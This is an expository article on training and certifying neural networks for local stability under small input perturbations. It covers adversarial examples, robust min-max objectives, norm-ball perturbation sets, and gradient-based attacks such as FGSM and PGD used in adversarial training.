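# Robust Optimisation for Models That Stay Stable Under Small Input Changes

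## What local stability is and why researchers want it guaranteed

A machine-learning model is locally stable at an input if no small change to that input, within preset limits, changes the model's decision. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph "stop sign" is locally stable at that photograph if it gives the same label to every copy altered within those limits. Researchers also call this property local robustness. Ordinary training does not produce it. For many networks that score well on fresh test images, a short computation finds an altered copy of a correctly classified image that looks the same to a person but that the network misclassifies.

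Work on the problem consists of training and proof. Training uses robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that seeks solutions which stay good when the data behind them change within stated limits. For a neural network, this means fitting the model to the worst permitted change of each training example instead of the original. The proof is a computation on the finished model which shows that, for a given input, no permitted change can alter the decision. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

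### Scores, margin and loss

A classifier takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. The input is a row of numbers, x = (x1, ..., xd), with one number per pixel if it is a greyscale image. The classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Write F_j(x) for the score of class j. If the correct class is y, the margin is

m(x) = F_y(x) − (the highest F_j(x) among the other classes j).

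The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The larger a positive margin is, the more a change to the input would have to reduce it to cause an error.

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple function, very often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct class. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. This loss is about 0.47 when m = 0.5, about 0.69 when m = 0, and above 2 when m = −2.

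The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change, one for each variable. The training procedure uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to move the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead use the gradient with respect to the input to change each pixel so that the loss rises. Much of this subject follows from the fact that both gradients take little compute.

### Small changes, measured

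Whether an input change counts as small depends on how its size is measured. A perturbation δ lists the amount by which each coordinate of the input changes, and a norm measures its size. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.1, the perturbation has an l-infinity norm of 0.1 but an l2 norm of 2.8.

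The ball of radius ε around x contains every input whose distance from x, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. With two coordinates the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square. Such a ball is the commonest choice of perturbation set, the set of changed inputs that the model must withstand. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, give the definition in its standard form. A classifier f is stable at x with radius ε if

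f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

That condition does not involve the correct label, so a model that is confidently wrong at x can still be stable there. A certificate then shows only that the model stays wrong throughout the ball. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead requires the decision to equal the true label everywhere in the ball. The two versions agree whenever the model classifies x correctly. In that case, stability depends only on the sign of the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, and the model is stable at x if that margin is positive. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, sets up the problem in the same way and points out that solving it exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

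### How ordinary networks fail

One argument for requiring stability, made in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the instrument to record. Digital images, for example, often store eight bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If the classes are well separated, the classifier should give the same answer throughout an l-infinity ball of that radius around an image.

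Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They spelled out the common assumption that a model assigns a high probability to the correct class within some small radius of a training image. They tested it by searching for the smallest l2 perturbation that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. They named the perturbed images adversarial examples.

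In their comparison, random noise did far less damage than these perturbations. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy on its training images of handwritten digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, about half of a sample was still classified correctly. Chance therefore seldom produces an adversarial example, although a search nearly always finds one.

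Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels. Changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·a·n, where n is the number of pixels and a is the average absolute weight. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score rises by 3.92, although no pixel changes visibly.

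A well-known example from the same paper starts with a photograph of a panda. The perturbation added to it is the sign of each entry in the input gradient of the loss, multiplied by 0.007, which for that network matches the smallest step of an eight-bit image. The original and the altered copy look identical to a person, but the network classifies the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview, reprints the result with these figures.

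On handwritten digits, the same one-step method with a radius of 0.25 gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people still read them easily. OpenAI also describes adversarial images that still fool a classifier after somebody prints them on ordinary paper and photographs them with a phone. In one case, the classifier labelled a washer as a safe.

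### Searching, proving and counting

An attack searches for adversarial examples, and finding one proves that the model is unstable at that input. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is stable there, because attacks are heuristics and, as Kaulen and colleagues note, can miss adversarial examples.

A verifier tries to prove that a model is stable at a given input within a given radius. It is sound if it never certifies an unstable input as stable. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, so that a failure to certify always means an adversarial example exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey from the formal verification side, describes completeness as freedom from false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" for every input is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that certifies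 inputs often and quickly. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, the input may be unstable, or the method may be too imprecise to prove it stable. Some methods also relax soundness by allowing a wrong certificate with a small probability set beforehand, such as one in a thousand.

Researchers report three percentages, and it is easy to confuse them. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images:

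- The model classifies 900 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%.
- A stated attack at a stated radius fools the model on 300 of those, which leaves 600. Its empirical robust accuracy is 60%.
- A sound verifier proves stability at that radius for 450 of the 600. Its certified accuracy is 45%.

For the remaining 150 images, nobody has found a small change that causes an error or proved that none exists, so the true share of images on which the model is both correct and stable lies between 45% and 60%. A stronger attack can lower the upper figure and a tighter verifier can raise the lower one, without any change to the model.

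A low certified accuracy is weak evidence that a model is fragile, because, as Brau and colleagues argue, robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Heavy training may make a network hard to fool while leaving no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is trivial to certify, since a formula gives the exact distance from any input to the boundary between classes. If those distances are tiny, its certificates are correct but of little use.

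### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Let the score of class A be ReLU(x1 + x2) and the score of class B be ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.3, and let A be the correct class. The margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.3.

At the input (0.5, 0.4), the first neuron gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1, so m = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the network is right. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.2 in either direction, x1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.6. This perturbation set is a square, the l-infinity ball of radius 0.2.

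Can m become negative somewhere in that square?

Testing individual points can't prove that the model is stable across the square. The margin is 0.7 at (0.6, 0.5) and 0.3 at (0.4, 0.3), but these positive values don't rule out a negative margin at one of the infinitely many other points. A single negative margin would prove the model unstable, while proving it stable requires an argument that covers the whole square. With two inputs, a person could plot the function and check, but this is impossible for a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, which has 150,528 inputs.

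### The case for guarantees

In *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), Shaham, Yamada and Negahban treated local stability as a robust optimisation problem. Robust optimisation addresses a long-standing concern that the best solution for today's data can become poor or infeasible after a slight change in the data, since measurements always contain slight errors. Practitioners define an uncertainty set around the data and look for a solution that works for every member of the set. Shaham et al. placed a ball around each training image and trained the network on the point in the ball with the greatest loss, which makes training a min-max problem. They wanted stability because images that look alike to people should receive the same class, and because attackers can make many systems fail easily and consistently, using adversarial examples that simple procedures generate and different models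 share.

They set out to increase local stability, and their algorithm made networks harder to fool in experiments, but they did not prove any network stable. Finding the exact worst point near each input was intractable, so the algorithm took one approximate step towards it at each update.

Researchers began to seek proofs largely because they saw unproved defences fail. Brau and colleagues describe how this usually happens. Someone proposes a defence and shows that it withstands known attacks, and then a stronger or just better-tuned attack weakens it. Li and colleagues name this contest between attacks and defences as the motive for certified methods. A certificate ends the contest for the inputs it covers, because it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

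Several AI safety agendas include the broader argument that good average performance does not protect a model from attackers. Suppose a model errs on one input in a million. If ten million inputs arrive at random each day, the operator should expect about ten errors a day, which is tolerable for many uses. But an attacker can search for an input that fails and send it repeatedly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases part of its Alignment Project on this point. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the idea of high-stakes settings, in which a single error could cause large-scale harm. It concludes that safety arguments about average behaviour do not give high assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare and unsafe states. It also calls robustness guarantees "our only line of defence" for models in open environments.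 That claim is too strong, since operators can also monitor a system and limit what it can do, but the argument about average behaviour does not depend on it.

One bound that AISI asks for would relate an attacker's power to the greatest harm a system's mistakes could cause, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommendation of a hundred times the proper dose. Another would limit the probability that there are any remaining jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Both are worst-case guarantees, and neither is stated in terms of a ball around an input.

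*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) places adversarial robustness under the first of its four problems, withstanding hazards. Its concern is that people use neural networks to detect intruders and malware, and a detector fails if an adversary can learn to evade it. The paper recommends better certification as one research direction, but it also warns against focusing too heavily on small norm-bounded perturbations, because attackers don't need to make malware resemble a harmless program.

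*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It calls adversarial training "the principal technique" for robustness against malicious users, but says that attacks on modern systems still routinely succeed. It also calls for quantitative risk bounds like those engineers supply for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but says that present methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Its targets for formal verification include AI-written code, the software scaffolding around models and containment measures. It does not name certificates of stability within small balls around single inputs among these targets.

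### Worst cases without the ball

These documents firmly support the claim that worst-case behaviour matters and that good average performance does not measure it. People often add a second claim, that local guarantees are the way to ensure good worst-case behaviour. That claim holds only if the dangerous inputs lie inside the perturbation set, the proof is feasible for the model, and the decision that the certificate guarantees will not change is correct.

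*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, roughly accepts the first claim but puts little weight on the second. It argues that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind capability, and its best evidence comes from Go. An adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it 97% of the time. The adversary played legal moves on an ordinary board and did not use small input perturbations. FAR.AI gave a subjective estimate of 20% for the chance that the field would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, and said it was more excited by alignment methods that keep working when some of the models involved are exploitable.

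FAR.AI's standard for "solved" also differs from local stability, and a system could meet either one without meeting the other. Under FAR.AI's standard, nobody can practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe, but bounded errors are acceptable, such as an attacker tricking the system into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. Local stability requires that the decision stay the same everywhere within the ball, even where a change would be harmless, and places no limit on harm outside it.

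A local stability guarantee is best justified when the measuring instrument's precision sets the radius, as in the argument about eight-bit images. A classifier that changes its answer within that radius is responding to differences the camera never recorded, so the case for the guarantee doesn't depend on a theory of what attackers want. Text has no such natural radius. AISI lists as a new question whether a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model reads, can be modelled as a perturbation at all, and it knows of no earlier work on this.

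## Choosing the perturbations and writing the worst-case objective

Training a model for local stability requires an objective, a number for the computer to minimise. The developer must first decide which input changes the model has to withstand. In robust optimisation, the objective is then the worst outcome under those changes, so training looks for the model whose worst outcome is least bad.

### From Wald's rule to a training objective

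That rule goes back to Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory. Suppose decision A costs 1 in good conditions and 10 in bad ones, while decision B costs 4 in either. Wald's rule compares the worst costs, 10 and 4, and picks B. It uses no probabilities. Someone who knew that bad conditions come up one time in ten would pick A, at an expected cost of 1.9. The rule therefore gives up some average performance for protection, and it makes most sense when nobody can supply a credible probability. The behaviour of an attacker is a case of that kind. (Many later writers call the rule maximin, since in terms of payoffs it means maximising the smallest one. With costs instead of payoffs it becomes min-max.)

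According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), optimisation researchers began in the 1950s with stochastic programs, which minimised expected cost under a known probability distribution. In practice nobody knows the distribution precisely, and the expectation can take a great deal of computation. In 1973 Soyster replaced the distribution with a set of possible data and optimised against the worst member. Few people followed this up until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others developed it into a field. The standard book, *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), calls it a methodology for optimisation problems with uncertain data. An earlier paper, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), noted that solutions that break down badly after small data changes are "not uncommon",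 and required constraints to hold for all "meaningful" realisations of the data. Whoever chooses the set has to decide which realisations are meaningful, because the mathematics cannot determine this.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the version that most later work on neural networks uses:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

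Here θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the perturbation set and L for the loss. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful permitted change to one example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting loss. Because the maximisation is inside the minimisation, the perturbation is chosen after the parameters are fixed, as it would be by an attacker who knows the model.

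Averaging over the perturbation set does not work well, though it would take much less computation than maximising. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack. The attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

The objective takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over examples, so a low value limits how many examples can fail but does not guarantee that every one is stable. Whenever a classifier errs, the usual logarithmic loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average worst-case loss is 0.07, at most about a tenth of the examples can have an error anywhere in their perturbation sets. Mądry and colleagues stress the limiting case, in which the loss is close to zero and no permitted attack succeeds. Both statements hold only for the true maximum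 loss, and an attack (the subject of the next section) may find a smaller value.

### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the true maximum. Let the margin be m(x) = w1x1 + ... + wdxd + b when class A is correct. Moving coordinate i by δi changes the margin by wiδi. In an l-infinity ball of radius ε, the most harmful perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and the margin falls by

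ε(|w1| + ... + |wd|),

which is ε times the l1 norm of the weights. No perturbation in the ball can do more damage, because coordinate i can never take away more than ε|wi|.

A model with weights (2, −1) and b = 0 has a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0.5). With ε = 0.2, the worst input is (0.8, 0.7), where the margin is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. The margin falls by 0.6, which matches the formula's 0.2 × 3. By the same formula, the margin reaches zero at a radius of 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the model is stable at this input for every smaller radius.

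Since the loss rises as the margin falls, the worst-case loss is just the loss at the reduced margin, log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖1))). In the example it is 0.34 instead of 0.20. The inner maximisation has disappeared, and what remains is an ordinary minimisation over the weights. Other norms change only the amount that comes off the margin:

| Norm that limits the perturbation | Most harmful perturbation | Fall in the margin | Fall for weights (2, −1), ε = 0.2 |
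|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Every coordinate moves by ε | ε × sum of absolute weights | 0.60 |
| l2 | Coordinates move in proportion to their weights | ε × l2 norm of the weights | 0.45 |
| l1 | Only the coordinate with the largest weight moves | ε × largest absolute weight | 0.40 |

The l-infinity formula shows why many small weights make a model fragile. Two models can both have weights with an l2 norm of 1, even though one has a weight of 1 on one pixel and the other has a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixels. If every pixel can move by 0.01, the first model's margin can fall by 0.01 and the second model's by 1. Random changes of ±0.01 typically shift either margin by about 0.01, so a test with random noise would not reveal the hundredfold difference in the worst case.

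Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a linear model (logistic regression) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after the worst l-infinity perturbation of radius 0.25.

### When a worst case equals a penalty on the weights

Statisticians have long used regularisation, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss, usually to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. In some linear problems, minimising this penalised loss is equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss over a set of input perturbations.

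The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, considered a data matrix with one row per example and one column per feature, and let an adversary disturb column i by any vector of length at most ci. For coefficients w, they proved that the worst possible length of the residual, the list of prediction errors, is

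(length of the undisturbed residual) + c1|w1| + ... + cd|wd|.

The proof has two steps. First, disturbing column i shifts the residual by at most ci|wi|, so the residual's length can grow by at most the sum of these terms. Second, the adversary can reach that sum by making every shift point along the residual. For example, if the residual has length 5, the coefficients are (2, −1) and both limits ci are 0.1, the worst-case length is 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.3.

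The equivalence requires each limit to cover one feature's column across the whole data set, independently of the other columns. It also requires the error to be the length of the residual, not its square, although the squared version gives the same solutions after a change in the penalty's coefficient. To recover the standard lasso, all the limits must be equal and the columns normalised. If the limit applies instead to the total size of the disturbance to the matrix, the penalty becomes the l2 norm of the coefficients. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, presents these results alongside a similar one for support vector machines.

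A support vector machine is a linear classifier with loss max(1 − m, 0), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that minimising the sum of these losses plus c‖w‖, where w is the weight vector, is the same as minimising the worst-case sum when an adversary can perturb the training examples by a total of c. The perturbations are measured in the norm dual to the one on the weights (l-infinity if the penalty is an l1 norm, l2 if it is l2). The proof also requires that no linear classifier separates the training data. Every classifier then puts some example on the wrong side, and the adversary can apply the whole perturbation to that example, where all of it raises the loss. When the data are separable, part of the perturbation may only reduce a margin that is above 1, which doesn't raise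 the loss, so c‖w‖ can overstate the increase.

This theorem differs from local stability because all the examples share one perturbation budget. With 1,000 examples and c = 1, the adversary can move one example by 1 or each of them by 0.001. Min-max training gives every example its own ball, so a radius of 1 would allow a total movement of 1,000. Xu and colleagues consider such sets too conservative for noise, which seldom pushes every example in its worst direction at once. That objection is weaker when an attacker perturbs each input separately after training.

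With a separate ball for each example, the penalty is inside the loss, as in the logistic formula above. This penalty can shrink towards zero once the margin is large, whereas an ordinary penalty remains. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained successfully with perturbations of radius 0.25, but an l1 penalty on its first layer left training error above 5%, even with a coefficient of only 0.0025.

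Regression shows the same difference. If r is the prediction error, the worst squared error in an l-infinity ball is (|r| + ε‖w‖1)². Expanding the square gives a term that multiplies |r| by the weights' norm, so the loss and the penalty no longer separate. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) finds that adversarial training gives solutions like those of the familiar penalties only in some settings. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, work out the exact conditions under which the two are equivalent in linear regression. The lasso theorem does not imply that ordinary weight penalties make a deep network locally stable.

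### Which changes belong in the set

So far we have taken the perturbation set as given. In practice, the choice of set determines which attacker the model is trained to resist. *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) describes the distance and the budget as defining a specific attacker that the model should resist.

The choice of norm determines the pattern of change. An l-infinity ball suits small changes spread over the whole image, and an l1 ball suits changes concentrated in a few pixels. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, trained with the l2 norm because they thought it reasonable in most settings to defend against attackers who make larger changes to influential features. Norm balls are popular partly because they are convenient. Cullen, Montague and colleagues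 (2025), in *Position*, note that norm balls apply to many kinds of system, make attacks easy to construct and correspond roughly to what people can perceive.

The radius should come from the application where possible, for instance from a sensor's precision or from the largest change that leaves the correct label intact. These can differ widely. For handwritten digits, the sensor's precision gives a radius of 1/255, while the largest change that preserves the label gives at least 0.25.

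Some harmless changes are large in every norm. Suppose an image contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, 28 pixels high, and the camera moves sideways by one pixel. The change has an l-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible, and an l2 norm of about 5.3. A norm ball large enough to contain it would also contain images of different things. Cullen and colleagues warn that norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. For rotations, a developer can define the set by angle, such as all copies of the image turned by at most ten degrees. The inner maximisation then runs over the angle alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of stickers on a stop sign. These need a set that allows large changes in a small region and none elsewhere.

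For text, the perturbation set is a finite list of sentences rather than a ball. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable substitutes, the set contains 5^20 sentences, about 95 trillion. Allowing at most two substitutions per sentence reduces it to 3,121, few enough to check one by one. If the model's score is a sum of separate contributions from each word, the worst substitute for one word does not depend on the others, so 100 evaluations are enough to find the worst of the 95 trillion sentences. This shortcut does not work for a neural network that processes words in context. Every sentence in the set must also keep the original label, and a substitute that is harmless in one sentence can reverse the meaning of another.

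### Converting a radius between norms

Researchers often want to know what a guarantee in one norm implies in another. If each of an image's d numbers changes by ε, the perturbation has l2 norm ε√d, which is the largest l2 norm in the l-infinity ball of radius ε. The largest l-infinity ball that fits inside an l2 ball of radius r therefore has radius r/√d.

A colour image 32 pixels wide and high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or about 2.3/255. Guaranteeing an l-infinity radius of 8/255 this way would require an l2 radius of about 1.74. For a fixed l2 radius, the guaranteed l-infinity radius shrinks as images grow. For a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees about 0.33/255, a third of one eight-bit step.

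In the other direction, the largest l2 ball that fits inside an l-infinity ball of radius ε also has radius ε, so an l-infinity guarantee of 8/255 gives an l2 guarantee of only 0.031. These figures follow from the geometry alone. The model may be stable well beyond them, but showing that requires a separate proof in the other norm.

### Perturbing the distribution instead of each input

A developer may worry more about a whole stream of inputs that differs from the training data than about one altered image. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the worst-case rule to probability distributions. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They present it as a response to plain robust optimisation, which they consider too cautious because it treats every member of the uncertainty set alike,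 however unlikely.

Sinha and colleagues brought the approach to neural networks. Their set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data distribution. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand, this distance is typically the smallest average squared distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. The objective is to minimise the largest average loss over all distributions in the set.

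The exact problem is intractable for deep networks, so they replaced the fixed budget with a price. For each training example, the algorithm looks for the input z that maximises

L(θ, z, y) − γ × (cost of moving x to z),

where γ is the price, and then updates the parameters on z. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, this function of z has a single peak, which gradient steps find quickly. Multiplying γ by ρ and adding the average of these maxima gives an upper bound on the worst average loss anywhere in the ball around the examples.

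That bound applies to the average loss because the adversary's budget is also an average. With 100 images and ρ = 0.01, the adversary can move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 1 and leave the other 99 alone. The average loss can be low even if the model fails completely on that one image. Sinha and colleagues show that on a test set their bound also covers the average of the images' individual worst-case losses, each within the same cost limit. But a bound of 0.2 would still allow errors on up to 29% of the images (0.2/0.69) and would not identify them, whereas a certificate of local stability applies to one particular input.

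The two objectives coincide if the adversary's limit applies to the largest movement instead of the average. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves this, and adds that an adversary with a limit on the average movement is more powerful than one who must keep every input's movement within the same limit. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the per-input case as a cost that is zero for movements up to ε and infinite beyond it. This jump makes it hard to prove statistical properties that can be proved for smoother costs.

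Sinha and colleagues' method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. On handwritten digits it kept accuracy at 99% or more and matched or beat other defences against imperceptible attacks, but it did worse against large ones. Its theory does not cover ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth, or large budgets, where γ is too low. Extending the bound from the examples to the population adds an error term that they admit may be too large for security-critical use. The approach suits gradual drift better than targeted attacks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, tests new methods of this family on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters as well as on images.

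### Signs of a badly chosen set

A developer can identify some radii that are too large before training by computing the distances between examples with different labels. If two such examples lie less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and stable at both. In the extreme case of an l-infinity radius of 0.5, every image with pixels between 0 and 1 can be turned into the same uniform grey, so only a model that gives all images the same class is stable everywhere.

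If the perturbation set is too large, the worst-case loss can stall during training near the value for uninformed guessing, which is about 0.69 with two equally common classes and 2.30 with ten. Training can stall in the same way if the network is too small, so repeating the run with a smaller radius is worthwhile before concluding that the set is too large.

A perturbation set that is too small is easier to overlook, because the results look good. An l-infinity ball of radius below 1/255 contains no eight-bit image except the original, so a model can be stable within it and still be unstable under the smallest change that an eight-bit file can store.

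A single radius can be a poor choice for tabular data with mixed units. If it covers both age in years and income in dollars, it allows a large change in age and almost none in income. In their work on support vector machines, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences to choose the norm and budget.

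## Training on the worst perturbation an attack can find

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation in a norm ball. No such formula exists for a deep network, so adversarial training uses the worst perturbation that an attack finds in a few steps. In each update, the attack first perturbs every example in a small batch while the parameters stay fixed. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples.

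### One step along the gradient

Close to an input x, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation δ: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the input gradient. The perturbation that most increases this approximation is the same as for a linear classifier, with g in place of the weights. In an l-infinity ball of radius ε, it is ε times the sign of each entry of g. Goodfellow and colleagues used this step, called the fast gradient sign method, to make the panda image. Shaham and colleagues derived the method from robust optimisation, along with the corresponding steps for the l2 and l1 norms.

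Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the losses on the original and the perturbed examples, while Shaham and colleagues trained on the perturbed examples alone. Shaham and colleagues expected training to take twice as long as usual because their method needs two forward and backward passes per update.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows both stages. Its margin is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.3, which equals 0.5 at the input (0.5, 0.4). A small increase in x1 raises both neurons equally and leaves the margin unchanged. A small increase in x2 raises the first neuron and lowers the second, so the margin grows at a rate of 2. With a radius of 0.2, the attack therefore leaves x1 unchanged and moves x2 from 0.4 to 0.2. The margin falls to 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.64.

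Suppose the constant 0.3 is the only trainable parameter and the learning rate is 0.1. At the attacked point, the derivative of the loss with respect to the constant is 0.475, so the update lowers the constant by 0.0475 and raises the margin there to about 0.15. The attack starts again at the next update, against the new parameters.

This attack found a margin of 0.1 at a single point of the square, which shows only that the worst-case margin of the original network is at most 0.1. Similarly, the loss at the attacked point is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training reduces this bound, but the true worst-case loss can stay high, so there is no guarantee even when training goes perfectly.

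### Projected gradient descent

A single step works well only if the loss stays roughly linear across the whole ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack for training, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) For an l-infinity ball of radius ε it works as follows:

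1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the ball, by returning any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then update the parameters on the final point.

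On the small network with α = 0.08 and a start at the original input, x2 goes from 0.4 to 0.32, 0.24 and then 0.16, which the projection returns to 0.2. The extra steps gain nothing here because the margin is linear along the whole path.

For handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

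To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly and had no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. They accepted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Using more steps and starts still made the attack stronger. Their digit network's accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start, but 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

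### What Danskin's theorem permits

When the parameters change, the worst perturbation changes too, and it is not obvious that the training gradient can ignore this. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s says when it can. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over a closed and bounded perturbation set, and suppose that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes in a direction h is

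the largest value of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y) over all worst perturbations δ*.

If there is only one worst perturbation, the gradient of φ is the gradient of L at that perturbation, so training can treat the perturbed input as an ordinary fixed example.

Neural networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. ReLU has a kink at zero, which Mądry and colleagues dismiss because training will almost never land exactly on it. A more serious problem is that the attack may miss the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem then does not strictly apply, although training seems to work anyway. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a worse possibility, where the parameter gradient at a suboptimal perturbation is zero and training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.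 Mądry and colleagues argue that the perturbation PGD finds is the worst in some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an adversary confined to that region, which is weaker than the adversary in the objective.

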